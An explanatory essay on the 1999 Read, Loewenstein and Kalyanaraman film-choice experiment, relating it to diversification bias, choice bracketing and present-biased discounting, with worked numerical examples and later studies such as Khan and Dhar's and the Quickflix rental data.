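# Lowbrow films tonight, highbrow films later: the 1999 choice experiment of Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman

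## Two findings from before 1999: people plan for variety and overweight the present

Psychologists and economists study intertemporal choice, which is how people decide between things that happen at different times. In one such study, *Mixing Virtue and Vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) let people choose films for several days, either all at once or one each day. People leaned towards lowbrow films for the same evening and highbrow films for later days. Those who chose all their films at once also picked more highbrow films and a more mixed set.

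Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman had predicted this by combining two older findings, one about variety and one about delay. They define a *vice* as something with a small immediate reward and a large delayed drawback, and a *virtue* as something with a small immediate drawback and a large delayed reward. Films fit these definitions loosely, since nobody suffers much from either kind. A lowbrow film counts as a vice because it gives more pleasure on the night and less benefit afterwards, while a highbrow film counts as a virtue because more of its benefit comes later. The terms don't imply moral judgment. Berman and Small observe that people often call exercise or healthy eating virtuous although neither is a moral matter. In *simultaneous choice*, a person picks the items for several future occasions in one sitting. In *sequential choice*, the person picks each item just before consuming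 it.

### Planning for variety

The finding about variety comes from marketing research. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, compared shoppers who buy several items on one trip with shoppers who buy one item before each occasion. In one of his studies, people chose snacks for three days, with some choosing all three snacks at once and others choosing one each day. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, report that 64% of the simultaneous choosers took three different snacks, against 9% of the sequential choosers. Here, *diversification* means this difference. Simonson attributed it to uncertainty about future tastes and a wish to keep the decision simple. Someone who doesn't know which snack she will want on Thursday can spread her risk by taking one of each.

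On that interpretation, variety is a sensible precaution. Read and Loewenstein doubted that interpretation and repeated the study with 378 undergraduates whose classes met once a week, offering six snacks ranging from Snickers bars to tortilla chips. They found the difference again, with 25 of 56 students in the standard simultaneous group choosing three different snacks, compared with 3 of 41 in the standard sequential group. The groups averaged 2.27 and 1.61, respectively, on a scale from 1 (the same snack three times) to 3 (all different).

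Further groups tested explanations that would make the variety reasonable. If people diversify because they are unsure what they like, tasting every snack beforehand should reduce variety, but the average with a taste was 2.29. If they diversify to learn about unfamiliar snacks, the promise of free samples right after choosing should also reduce it, but the average was 2.14, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Another group tested whether sequential choosers wanted variety but forgot what they had eaten. These students knew the whole schedule and could see their earlier picks, yet they averaged 1.66, hardly more than those without this information.

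Read and Loewenstein also asked the simultaneous choosers, in the second and third weeks, whether they would now prefer a different snack from the one they had planned, though they could not swap. Of the 84 students with complete answers, 37 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of those moved towards less variety. With six snacks to choose from, random switching would mostly have added variety, so chance is unlikely to explain this pattern. People seem partly aware that they will want less variety than they plan for. Another group chose one snack and then predicted their later picks, and the variety they predicted (1.90) fell between that of the sequential and simultaneous choosers.

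People plan for more variety than they turn out to want. Read and Loewenstein's first explanation is *time contraction*, in which a planner mentally shortens the gap between one occasion and the next. A second chocolate bar is much less enjoyable straight after the first, but just as enjoyable a week later. A planner who treats the week as if it were a few minutes expects to be tired of her favourite and chooses something else. Their model scales the gap by a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the planner takes the whole interval into account, and at 0 she plans as if she were going to eat everything together. People do overestimate how fast they will tire of things. Read and Loewenstein cite a study by Kahneman and Snell (1992) in which people ate a bowl of yogurt on each of seven days. They expected to like it much less by the end, but in fact liked it more.

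The order in which students arranged their snacks fits this account. Among those who took two of one kind and one of another, 65% of the simultaneous choosers put the odd one in the middle, compared with only 28% of the sequential choosers. A random order would put it there a third of the time. Someone who expects to be sick of her favourite by the second occasion, but to want it again by the third, would plan to have the other snack in between.

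Direct tests of time contraction gave more mixed results. Read and Loewenstein asked 122 graduate students to imagine choosing snacks both for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Those who began with the days planned less variety for the weeks (1.90) than for the days (2.32), presumably because the comparison made them notice how long a week is. Those who began with the weeks planned about the same variety for both. A test with real snacks and 61 students found a difference in the same direction (2.00 for weeks after days, 2.29 for weeks alone), but it was not statistically significant. In the main experiment, students who first imagined eating all three snacks at once then chose as much variety as anyone else. Read and Loewenstein suspected that this exercise had anchored them on a high number.

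The other explanation, *choice bracketing*, requires no mistake about time. People treat choices that arrive together as a single problem, for which the obvious rule is to take some of each option, whereas a choice that arrives alone suggests taking the best one. In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) call it broad bracketing when a person assesses the consequences of many choices together, and narrow bracketing when she makes each choice in isolation.

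Read and Loewenstein tested bracketing at Halloween in 1993, on 38 children who visited two neighbouring houses. Some children picked two chocolate bars at one house, and others picked one bar at each. All 13 who picked two together took different bars, compared with only 12 of the 25 who picked separately. Less than a minute passed between the two houses and no child ate anything on the way, so satiation and delay cannot explain the difference. Although the study was small and the experimenters sorted the children by the direction they were walking, the difference is large.

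More recent evidence supports bracketing in general. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, reran seven studies from the 1999 review with 896 Americans and found support for six. They left out the snack and Halloween studies, which they classed as field experiments. One study they repeated relates to vice and virtue. In the original, people imagined a week at a conference and ordered rich bread puddings in advance. Those who planned the week as a whole ordered 2.3 on average, while those who planned the weekdays and weekend separately ordered 4. Wong and Feldman also found that people ordered more puddings when they split the week in two. How people bracket choices can therefore affect how much of a vice they allow themselves, as well as how varied their choices are.

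Whether diversification is a bias depends on what people enjoy. In an experiment from *Which Is Better* (2001), participants chose audio tracks to hear one after another. They liked the low-variety sets most but were more likely to pick high-variety sets when they chose all the tracks at once.

### Overweighting the present

Planning for variety can explain why people choose a mix of films, but not why they schedule the highbrow ones for later days. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman used discounting, the tendency to give a benefit less weight the further off it is, to explain that order.

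In the standard economic model, *exponential discounting*, every period of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by the same factor δ (delta), usually a little below 1. A benefit x that arrives after d periods is worth δ^d × x today. Suppose that a larger benefit y arrives s periods after x. The person prefers to wait for y if

δ^(d+s) × y > δ^d × x, which simplifies to δ^s × y > x.

The delay d has dropped out. As time passes both benefits draw nearer by the same amount, and the ranking stays as it was.

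Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that only this curve ensures that a person who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it when everything turns out as she expected. Suppose that in 1956 she decides how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958. She will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the two years have the same relative importance then as they had in 1956. For this to hold at all dates, the discount rate must be constant. If a date gains weight merely because it is getting close, she may overturn the plan. Valuing a particular calendar date doesn't cause this problem. Strotz might value champagne on 26 September because it was his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in September.

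Economists call such a reversal *dynamic inconsistency*. A person prefers one option for a given date when she chooses in advance and another when the date comes, although she has learned nothing new. Dropping a film after reading a bad review would not count. The students who planned three different snacks and then wanted fewer kinds come much closer to fitting the definition, and Read and Loewenstein presented bracketing as a new source of dynamic inconsistency, in addition to the familiar one, discounting.

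Evidence that real discounting is not exponential came first from animals. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, took up Strotz's suggestion that value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. When pigeons' effective pecks brought grain only after a delay, their relative rates of pecking were inversely proportional to the delays. Ainslie recounts that this led to a hyperbola as the best description of how value declines. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a delay of D divides the value of a reward by 1 + kD, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, 10 units today are worth 10 and 15 units tomorrow are worth 7.5, so a person chooses the smaller reward. If both rewards are ten days further away, they are worth about 0.91 and 1.25, so she prefers the larger one. Once the ten days have passed, she switches to the smaller one.

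Economists mostly use a simpler version, the *beta-delta model*. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took it from a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak about altruism between generations, and applied it to conflict within one person. The weights on successive periods, starting with the present one, are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, and so on.

The factor β (beta) applies once, to everything that is not happening now, and δ then works as before. With Laibson's illustrative values, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weights are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582, so they drop steeply from now to the next period and barely fall after that. Economists call a β below 1 *present bias*, and β = 1 gives exponential discounting. Laibson's person is patient about the trade between next year and the year after, because β multiplies both. When next year becomes this year, β multiplies only the later year, and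 she becomes impatient about the same trade.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, add an arithmetic argument for taking β seriously. Someone who discounts exponentially and cares just 1% more about today than tomorrow must value a day one year off only about 2.6% as much as today (0.99^365). Nobody is that indifferent to next year, so even slight impatience over a day suggests that the discount rate isn't constant. They also stress that discounting applies to when people experience something pleasant or unpleasant, not when money changes hands. A person who receives cash today need not spend it today. Films suit these experiments better than cash because part of the pleasure comes while the film is running.

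### The two films in numbers

Suppose that the highbrow film gives 4 units of pleasure on the night and 8 later, and that the lowbrow film gives 8 on the night and 2 later. Let δ = 1, so that only β matters, and let β = 0.5. When choosing for tonight, the highbrow film is worth 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 and the lowbrow film 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9. When choosing for next week, all the pleasure is in the future, so β halves each film's total, making the highbrow film worth 6 and the lowbrow film 5.

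| | Tonight, β = 0.5 | Next week, β = 0.5 | Either date, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highbrow film | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Lowbrow film | 9 | 5 | 10 |

The person picks the lowbrow film for tonight and the highbrow film for next week. When next week arrives, the first column applies to that choice too, so she wants the lowbrow film instead. With β = 1, she picks the highbrow film for either date and sticks with it.

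Not every pair of films produces a reversal. Let a be the lowbrow film's advantage on the night (here 8 − 4 = 4) and b the highbrow film's later advantage (8 − 2 = 6). Tonight the lowbrow film wins if a is greater than βb. In advance β multiplies both sides and cancels, so the highbrow film wins if b is greater than a. A reversal therefore requires

βb < a < b,

which in the example reads 3 < 4 < 6. For these two films any β below two-thirds will do. If a is smaller than βb, the highbrow film wins even on the night, and if a is larger than b, the lowbrow film wins even a week ahead.

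Suppose the person with β = 0.5 chooses between the same two films for each of three nights, and one night's film does not affect her enjoyment of the next. If she chooses all three at once, she takes the lowbrow film for tonight and the highbrow film for the other two nights. If she chooses night by night, she takes the lowbrow film every time. Her simultaneous choices are more varied even though she has no preference for variety.

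## The 1999 experiments with films and lottery tickets

In the three-night example, a person with present bias picked more highbrow films, and a more mixed set, when she chose all her films at once. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman predicted both differences but explained them separately. They expected more virtues in simultaneous than in sequential choice because many of the items chosen simultaneously arrive only after a delay, and hyperbolic discounting implies that people prefer virtues for later and vices for now. They also expected a greater mix of virtues and vices, because people diversify when they choose several things together. Both predictions held in two experiments with real choices, one between highbrow and lowbrow films and the other between instant-win and prize-draw lottery tickets.

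### Choosing among 24 films

Participants in the film experiment chose from 24 videos. Milkman (2009) describes these choices as film rentals in a laboratory setting. In *Applications of Present Bias*, slides for an economics course, Bushong (2022) gives *Schindler's List*, Steven Spielberg's film about the Holocaust, as an example of the highbrow films and the romantic comedy *Four Weddings and a Funeral* as an example of the lowbrow ones. He adds that he chose neither the labels nor the films.

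*Four Weddings and a Funeral* only has to be lowbrow compared with the highbrow films. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, define the distinction in relative terms, calling vices "want" options and virtues "should" options. Their example pairs two Spielberg films, *Jurassic Park* and *Schindler's List*. In the notation of the condition βb < a < b, their definition requires only that a and b are both positive. It doesn't specify which film is better overall, so the labels don't guarantee that any participant will switch.

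Some readers have doubted the labels. Farrell (2004), in *More on Netflix*, published an email from Hunt Stilwell, who objected that the two kinds of film have about the same downsides for the viewer, apart perhaps from some wasted time. This objection matters little under the relative definition, since a difference in when the benefits arrive is enough. Mislabeled films would matter more, though they would usually make an effect look smaller rather than create one. If one film in ten in each category belonged in the other, and people chose films by their true kind, a real difference of 46 percentage points would be measured as about 37.

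Simultaneous and sequential choosers both pick their first film for the same evening, so present bias should not make their first choices differ. Their choices should differ only for later evenings, when simultaneous choosers watch films they picked in advance and sequential choosers decide on the day. Everyday film rental rarely separates the two conditions this clearly. A commenter on Farrell's post pointed out that Netflix, which then mailed subscribers DVDs from a list they had drawn up, fitted neither condition. Subscribers could move a lowbrow film to the top of the list just before the next shipment, or leave a highbrow one unwatched.

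Using films also avoids some problems with experiments on money. In a 1983 experiment that Milkman and colleagues describe, Ainslie and Haendel offered people a hypothetical choice between $50 immediately and $100 in six months. Someone might take the $50 for reasons other than impatience. Bushong lists several, including doubt that the later payment will arrive and the trouble of coming back to collect it. A choice between two films for the same evening removes both reasons, because any doubt or trouble about that evening applies equally to both films.

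According to Stilwell's summary, participants chose mostly lowbrow films when choosing sequentially and many more highbrow films when choosing simultaneously. Bushong reports that 66% chose a lowbrow film for the same evening, 37% for seven days later and 29% for 14 days later.

Bushong doesn't say which of the two conditions these shares come from. The shares for the two later films must come from simultaneous choosers, because sequential choosers by definition never choose in advance. The 66% could come from simultaneous choosers, from sequential choosers picking their first film, or from both. If the same people made all three choices, at least 37% must have chosen lowbrow for tonight and highbrow for two weeks later, since 66% made the first choice and 71% made the second. The minimum for lowbrow tonight and highbrow one week later is 29%.

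Most of the fall comes in the first week, with 29 points between tonight and day 7 and only 8 between day 7 and day 14. Present bias of the beta-delta kind would produce a drop in the first week and nothing after it, since β lowers everything in the future equally. Hyperbolic discounting, from which the 1999 paper derived its prediction, implies a large drop followed by a smaller one. Suppose that k is 1 per day and that a film's later benefits arrive a week after the viewing. For a viewing D days away, those benefits then carry a weight of

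(1 + D) / (8 + D)

relative to the pleasure on the night. That comes to 0.13 for tonight, 0.53 for day 7 and 0.68 for day 14. The reported shares have roughly this shape, but the difference between 37% and 29% is too small to carry much weight. If different people had chosen for each date, it would take about 260 of them per date for a gap of that size to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

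The shares don't determine β either. Bushong notes that the model's parameters are hard to estimate from choices of this type. A person who switches from lowbrow to highbrow shows only that her β is below a/b, and nobody observes a or b.

### Whether diversification alone could produce the result

A person who would prefer a lowbrow film on any night of the year might still include a highbrow one when she picks three together. Another commenter on Farrell's post gave the example of E. Haldeman-Julius, who sold his Little Blue Books at five cents each with a minimum order of a dollar. Customers had to buy at least 20, which encouraged them to add a few virtues to an order of vices. The entry on diversification bias at BehavioralEconomics.com similarly attributes the larger selection of virtues in the 1999 result to people's diversification strategy.

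Suppose someone without present bias values a lowbrow film at 12 and a highbrow film at 10, regardless of when she watches it. If she chooses one film at a time, she picks a lowbrow film each time. If she chooses all three together, she expects to tire of whatever she repeats, so she subtracts 3 from the value of the second film of a kind and 6 from the third. Three lowbrow films are then worth 12 + 9 + 6 = 27, while two lowbrow films and one highbrow film are worth 12 + 9 + 10 = 31. She chooses the mixed set, which raises her highbrow share from zero to a third.

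She would not go on to take two highbrow films, because that set is worth 12 + 10 + 7 = 29. Each mixed set contains one repeat, which lowers its value by 3 units, so the set with two of her favourites is worth more by the difference in value between the two kinds of film.

The same reasoning sets a limit for a whole group. Let p be the share of people who prefer lowbrow films, and suppose that nobody has present bias. In sequential choice each person takes her favourite kind every time, so the lowbrow share is p. In simultaneous choice, people who prefer lowbrow films take two of them and people who prefer highbrow films take one, so the lowbrow share is

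(2p + (1 − p)) / 3 = (1 + p) / 3.

The share (1 + p) / 3 is lower than p only when p is above one half, and then it is above one half as well. Diversification can therefore shrink a lowbrow majority but can't turn it into a minority. This is also true if only some people diversify, because the share is then between p and (1 + p) / 3.

In the film experiment, simultaneous choosers picked more highbrow films than sequential choosers. If diversification were the only cause, more than half of the simultaneous choosers' films would still have been lowbrow. The lowbrow shares were 66% for tonight and 37% and 29% for the two later viewings, an average of 44%, which suggests that diversification was not the only cause. Even if the figure for tonight came from sequential choosers, this conclusion would hold, because simultaneous choosers would have had to pick lowbrow films for tonight 84% of the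 time to bring their average up to half.

The order of the films is also hard to explain by diversification. If 66% of people preferred lowbrow films, and everyone chose their favourite kind first, the other kind second and their favourite kind again third, the lowbrow share would fall to 34% on day 7, close to the reported 37%, and then return to 66% on day 14.

| Lowbrow share | Tonight | Day 7 | Day 14 | Average |
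|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Bushong | 66% | 37% | 29% | 44% |
| Diversification, odd film in the middle | 66% | 34% | 66% | 55% |
| Diversification, odd film last | 66% | 66% | 34% | 55% |

A fall between tonight and next week is therefore weak evidence against diversification, since people who alternate would produce it too. The figure for day 14 is more informative. If everyone alternated, the shares for the later dates would average 50%, whichever order each person chose, but the reported shares average 33%.

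One way around the limit is to suppose that people expect to tire of lowbrow films faster than of highbrow ones. If the person in the example took 6 units off a second lowbrow film instead of 3, two lowbrow films and one highbrow film would be worth 28 to her, while one lowbrow film and two highbrow films would still be worth 29. She would then choose two highbrow films and one lowbrow film. If she also liked to start with her favourite, her plan would look the same as that of someone with present bias.

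Another possibility is that people spread their choices over titles and ignore the two categories. If 14 of the 24 films were highbrow, people picking at random would choose 42% lowbrow films, close to the 44% reported. But they would choose about 42% on every date, so this could explain the average and not the decline from 66% to 29%.

Asking people to choose just one film, either for tonight or for an evening next week, would better separate the effect of delay from that of diversification, because a person who picks a single film has nothing to diversify. If people still leaned towards lowbrow films for tonight and highbrow films for next week, the reason could not be that they tire of lowbrow films faster.

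Discounting and diversification can each produce both extra virtues and a greater mix, although Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman separated the two causes by attributing the extra virtues to discounting and the greater mix to diversification. Present bias alone led the person in the three-night example to a mixed set, and diversification alone adds a highbrow film to the set of someone who prefers lowbrow films. The causes can also work together. One of Farrell's commenters reported that he and his wife usually rented one vice film and one virtue film, always watched the vice film first, and often returned the other unwatched. Diversification could explain what they rented, and present bias what they watched. The strongest evidence in the 1999 figures for a cause other than diversification is that highbrow films took more than half the places and lowbrow choices were concentrated on the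 first evening.

### Instant-win and prize-draw tickets

The lottery experiment repeated the comparison with instant-win and prize-draw tickets. The instant-win ticket counts as the vice because its reward is immediate, while the holder of a prize-draw ticket has to wait for the draw. The prize-draw ticket counts as the virtue only if it offers something worth waiting for, such as a larger prize or a better chance of winning.

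Suppose the chance of a prize is worth 4 units on the instant-win ticket and 6 on the prize-draw ticket, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. If the ticket is for use today, the instant-win ticket is worth 4 and the prize-draw ticket is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. If it is for use next week, β halves both values, so the instant-win ticket is worth 2 and the prize-draw ticket is worth 3. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman again found that people chose more virtues, and a greater mix, when they made their choices simultaneously.

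This makes it harder to explain the film result by something peculiar to films. A person might plan to watch *Schindler's List* next week because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches such films, but few people would think better of themselves for waiting for a prize draw. Boredom is also less of a problem, because someone who wins money one week will be just as glad to win it the next.

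On the other hand, the tickets bring back a problem that the films avoided, because participants may not fully trust a delayed payment. Two films for the same evening are available at the same time, but two tickets for the same day can pay out at different times. If a participant thinks there is a 50% chance that any later payment will fall through, her doubt has the same effect as a β of 0.5. It lowers the value to her of only the prize-draw ticket when she chooses for today, but of both tickets when she chooses for next week, so she switches between them even though she isn't impatient.

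The prizes are also money, which winners don't have to spend on the day they get it. Bushong summarises a 2015 experiment in which Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had 102 people at Berkeley divide both tedious work and money between dates. They found strong evidence of present bias for the work but only weak evidence for the money. An instant-win ticket may tempt people because finding out straight away is exciting. Someone who enjoys the suspense of waiting for a draw would not see the instant-win ticket as the vice.

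Diversification is a possible explanation here too, since people also diversify among gambles. In the second experiment of *Which Is Better*, participants chose among three gambles that differed in the probability of winning and in expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. Those who chose all their gambles at once took far more of the ones with low expected value than those who chose one at a time, and rated their enjoyment lower. A low expected value is not a delayed benefit, so a preference for delayed benefits would not explain those choices. Diversification would also lead someone who prefers instant-win tickets to include a prize-draw ticket when she picks several together. More prize-draw tickets in simultaneous choice are therefore evidence of discounting only if they turn a majority for instant-win tickets into a minority.

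## Later studies with films, 2007 to 2009

Someone may choose a lowbrow film for tonight because she expects to choose a highbrow one next time. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, tested this idea with films like those in the 1999 experiment. They asked whether merely knowing that another choice is coming changes what people choose.

### Knowing that another choice will follow

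Khan and Dhar asked 15 students to rate films using the 1999 paper's definitions of highbrow and lowbrow. They kept four highbrow films, including *Schindler's List* and the bird documentary *Winged Migration*, and four lowbrow ones, including *Bruce Almighty* and *Ocean's Eleven*. Another 15 students rated these films from 1 (more of a vice) to 9 (more of a virtue). The highbrow films averaged 7.83 and the lowbrow films 2.06, so students did see them as virtues and vices, which Hunt Stilwell had doubted. But Khan and Dhar had told these raters that people feel guiltier about choosing a vice, and guilt is not part of the 1999 definition.

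They then offered 80 undergraduates a free film rental for the current weekend. Half knew that they would get another free film the following week, and the other half knew of only one choice. Of the 40 who knew of only one choice, 23 (57.5%) picked a lowbrow film, compared with 32 (80%) of the 40 who expected another. If one of those 32 had picked a highbrow film, the difference would have missed the usual threshold of statistical significance.

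Khan and Dhar attribute the difference to guilt. People expect to feel guilty about choosing a vice, which normally holds them back. Someone who knows she will choose again next week can tell herself that she'll be virtuous then, so she expects to feel less guilty about a vice now. In their later experiment with snacks, expected guilt about choosing a cookie averaged 4.60 out of 7 when people chose only once and 3.16 when they expected to make the same choice again in a week.

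A taste for balance could produce the same result. Someone who wants one film of each kind and is impatient would take the lowbrow one first and the highbrow one the following week. The film experiment could not test for this switch because it ended after the first choice. Khan and Dhar therefore ran a second experiment in which 60 women on an MBA course chose between highbrow magazines (*The Economist* and *Fortune*) and lowbrow ones (*Xtra* and *Social Pages*) in two successive weeks.

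| Share choosing a lowbrow magazine | First week | Second week | Both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the second choice | 53% | 40% | 47% |
| Aware of the second choice | 83% | 53% | 68% |

In the second week, the women who knew about the second choice chose slightly more lowbrow magazines than the other group, though the difference was not significant. If they had been aiming for balance, they should have chosen fewer, to make up for their lowbrow first week. Individual choices are also hard to reconcile with balance. Khan and Dhar report that 37% of the women who knew about the second choice switched between the two kinds of magazine, against 67% of those who didn't. These shares imply that, of the 25 women who knew about the second choice and started with a lowbrow magazine, only 10 then chose a highbrow one.

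A separate study with 66 women tested whether people are too optimistic about their next choice. Some predicted which magazine they would want the following week, and 67% of them named a highbrow one. Others made no prediction and just chose a magazine that week, and 36% of them took a highbrow one.

These two studies are evidence against the explanation that people plan for balance and carry out the plan. People might still plan for balance and then change their minds, as many of Read and Loewenstein's students did with their snacks. Such people would also predict a highbrow magazine and then take a lowbrow one. Khan and Dhar tested this in a further experiment by fixing next week's snack. When people knew they would get a yogurt next week, 90% took a cookie now, compared with 47.5% of those making a single choice. When they knew they would get a cookie next week, 42.5% took a cookie now.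 If people wanted one of each, the fixed cookie should have reduced cookie choices as much as the fixed yogurt increased them, leaving only 5% choosing a cookie. But with 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate taste for balance.

### Whether this contradicts the 1999 result

Khan and Dhar contrast their findings with the view that people show more self-control when they consider several choices together, for which they cite *Choice Bracketing* and other work. The 1999 film experiment seems at first to support that view, since simultaneous choosers picked more highbrow films. But in the magazine experiment, women who had two choices in mind picked more vices over the two weeks.

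But the women in the magazine experiment who knew about the second choice were still sequential choosers, because they did not make that choice in advance. Simultaneous choosers have to choose their later films in advance, so they can't put off a virtuous choice and then fail to make it.

The earlier example of the two films can fit both results. With β = 0.5, the lowbrow film was worth 9 for tonight and the highbrow film 8. Suppose guilt lowers the value of the lowbrow film by 2 when the person thinks only of tonight, but by only 0.5 when she expects to watch a highbrow film later. In a single choice, the lowbrow film is then worth 7, so she picks the highbrow one. When she expects to watch a highbrow film later, the lowbrow film is worth 8.5, so she picks that. For a later night, the highbrow film is worth more even without guilt, by 6 to 5. Over three nights she chooses as follows.

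| | First night | Second night | Third night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night by night, each choice a surprise | highbrow | highbrow | highbrow |
| Night by night, knowing there will be three | lowbrow | lowbrow | highbrow |
| All three at once | lowbrow | highbrow | highbrow |

Telling her about the later choices raises her number of lowbrow films from none to two, as Khan and Dhar would expect. Making her choose all the films at once lowers it from two to one, in line with the 1999 result. The findings conflict only if thinking about several choices has the same effect as making them all at once.

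However, guilt complicates the interpretation of the 1999 shares. A simultaneous chooser who has put *Schindler's List* down for next week has already made a virtuous choice for later, much like the people who knew a yogurt was coming, so she may feel freer to take a lowbrow film tonight. Some of the difference between tonight's film and next week's could then come from reduced guilt instead of the delay itself.

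### Highbrow films that customers kept longer

Online DVD rental let researchers study advance choices outside the laboratory. According to Decision Science News, Dan and Dominique Goldstein hypothesized in 2006 that Netflix customers leave highbrow films such as *The Seventh Seal* lying around and return lowbrow ones such as *Meet the Fockers* right away.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, tested the idea on records from Quickflix, then Australia's second-largest online DVD rental company. They examined 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers between March and June 2006. Each customer paid a flat monthly fee to have three discs at home at a time, with no late fees. Whenever a customer returned a disc, Quickflix, like Netflix, posted the next available film from her ordered list. Customers were therefore choosing for later when they listed a film, and for tonight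 when they picked one of the discs at home. If they have present bias, they should list highbrow films but put off watching them once they arrive.

Milkman and colleagues placed films on a scale from lowbrow to highbrow using ratings by 145 American volunteers. Each volunteer rated 60 films twice from 1 to 7, once for how much each was a "should" film (a virtue) and once for how much it was a "want" film (a vice). The *should-minus-want score* is the "should" rating minus the "want" rating. Quickflix stocked 500 of the rated films. The researchers worked out how the scores of those 500 varied with recorded features such as genre, age and classification, and used the result to estimate scores for all 17,258 titles in the library.

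The highest score went to *Kokoda Frontline*, an Australian documentary from 1942 about the war in Papua New Guinea, and the lowest to *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film. Because the features explained only 44% of the variation in the ratings, the scores distinguish between kinds of film better than between individual films. Two documentaries of the same age and classification get similar scores even if one is much more demanding to watch.

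The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation by which its score was higher, or about six hours on the average 12-day rental. As an illustration, Milkman and colleagues predict that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17% longer, or about a day and a half, than the science-fiction thriller *Alien vs. Predator*. At 2% per standard deviation, the two films' scores must be more than seven standard deviations apart, so the example is extreme.

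It is also unclear whether customers put off *Kokoda Frontline* and similar films because they are improving. When Milkman and colleagues related holding times directly to films' features, they found that customers kept documentaries only about 1% longer than otherwise similar films, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. Yet raters had given documentaries much higher scores than any other well-represented genre. By the same estimates, the age of a film from 1942 adds about 6% to its holding time. Across all the features, those that raised the score tended to lengthen the rental, with a correlation of 0.53, so the general pattern doesn't depend on documentaries.

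### Films returned out of order

A second test is closer to the idea of dynamic inconsistency, because it follows the same person's ranking of the same two films. Milkman and colleagues examined 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had received one after the other. In each pair, the customer had ranked the first film higher on her list and received the second before returning the first. In 1,478 pairs, or 12%, she returned the second film first. This happened in 13.3% of pairs when the first film had the higher should-minus-want score, and in 11.3% when it had the lower one.

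After adjusting for differences between customers and in film length, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. The abstract gives this as "a 1.3% increase", but it is an increase of about 11% relative to the 12% baseline. Across the 6,019 pairs in which the more highbrow film came first, 1.3 points amounts to about 80 extra reversals. Customers therefore had other reasons for the great majority of the 1,478 reversals.

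The gap is much smaller than the 29-point fall in lowbrow choices between tonight and next week in the 1999 experiment, but the two numbers measure different things. Many Quickflix pairs contained films with similar scores, such as two comedies, while the 1999 participants chose between clearly different kinds of film. Quickflix customers had also picked both films themselves and could watch the other one the next day. Some had already watched the first film when the second arrived, so they could not reverse the order, and Milkman and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as conservative.

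A more serious difficulty is that Quickflix knew when it sent out a disc and when it got the disc back, but not when anyone watched it. If a customer watches a lowbrow film first but posts both discs back together, no reversal appears in the records. If she watches a documentary first and then lends it to her father, she appears to have put off watching it. Such errors would mostly hide a real effect if they were equally common for all films, but they could create a false one if people keep highbrow discs longer after watching them.

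Milkman and colleagues also had to guess how long discs spent in the post. They assumed one day, which they think was too short, and the effect on reversals grew when they assumed more. They kept to one day because a longer assumption might select films that tend to stay in customers' homes. The list is also an imperfect record of plans, because a customer who puts a documentary above a comedy wants it to arrive first but may not have decided which to watch first.

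### Other reasons for keeping a film

Customers might keep highbrow films longer because they like them more and want to rewatch them or lend them out. But Milkman and colleagues found that films with higher scores were slightly less popular. When they looked only at the 200 most popular titles, the effect on holding time grew by over 30%. However, they measured popularity by how often customers rented a film, and customers may love a documentary that few others rent.

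Another possibility is that customers are rarely in the mood for a highbrow film but value having one at hand when the mood comes, in which case keeping it for weeks is sensible. Milkman and colleagues reasoned that experience might teach people to stop procrastinating but wouldn't change a sensible habit. They found that the effect of the score on holding time shrank with the number of films a customer had rented since January 2006. The effect was about 2.1% at average experience and 1.3% one standard deviation above it. Customers did not turn away from highbrow films as they gained experience, so they seem to have started watching them sooner. The effect on reversals also shrank, but not significantly.

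This is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The number of past rentals depends on how heavily customers rent as well as how long they have been renting, and heavy users may always have treated the two kinds of film more alike. Milkman and colleagues also analysed 1,900 frequent renters individually and found that the effect shrank with experience for 51.4% of them. They report this majority as significant, but a split at least that uneven would often occur by chance in a group of this size. Also, a customer who keeps films for the right mood could learn from experience how seldom that mood comes, and plan accordingly.

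Finally, Milkman and colleagues asked 121 people who had returned a pair of films out of order why they had done so. Of these, 64.5% said the lowbrow film had been more appealing when the time came, 31.4% said they had been saving the highbrow film for the right mood, and 4.1% said they had liked the highbrow film so much that they kept it. Respondents could choose only among these three answers and might barely have remembered what they did, but most picked the explanation closest to present bias.

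### Replications and streaming

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 1999 film experiment. Khan and Dhar's film experiment and the Quickflix study change the design too much to count as one. There is also some reason to be cautious about the guilt explanation, which is related to licensing, the idea that an earlier choice can make people feel entitled to indulge themselves. FORRT's *Studies published in the 2000s*, part of a catalogue of replication attempts, lists a failed replication of Khan and Dhar's 2006 paper on licensing.

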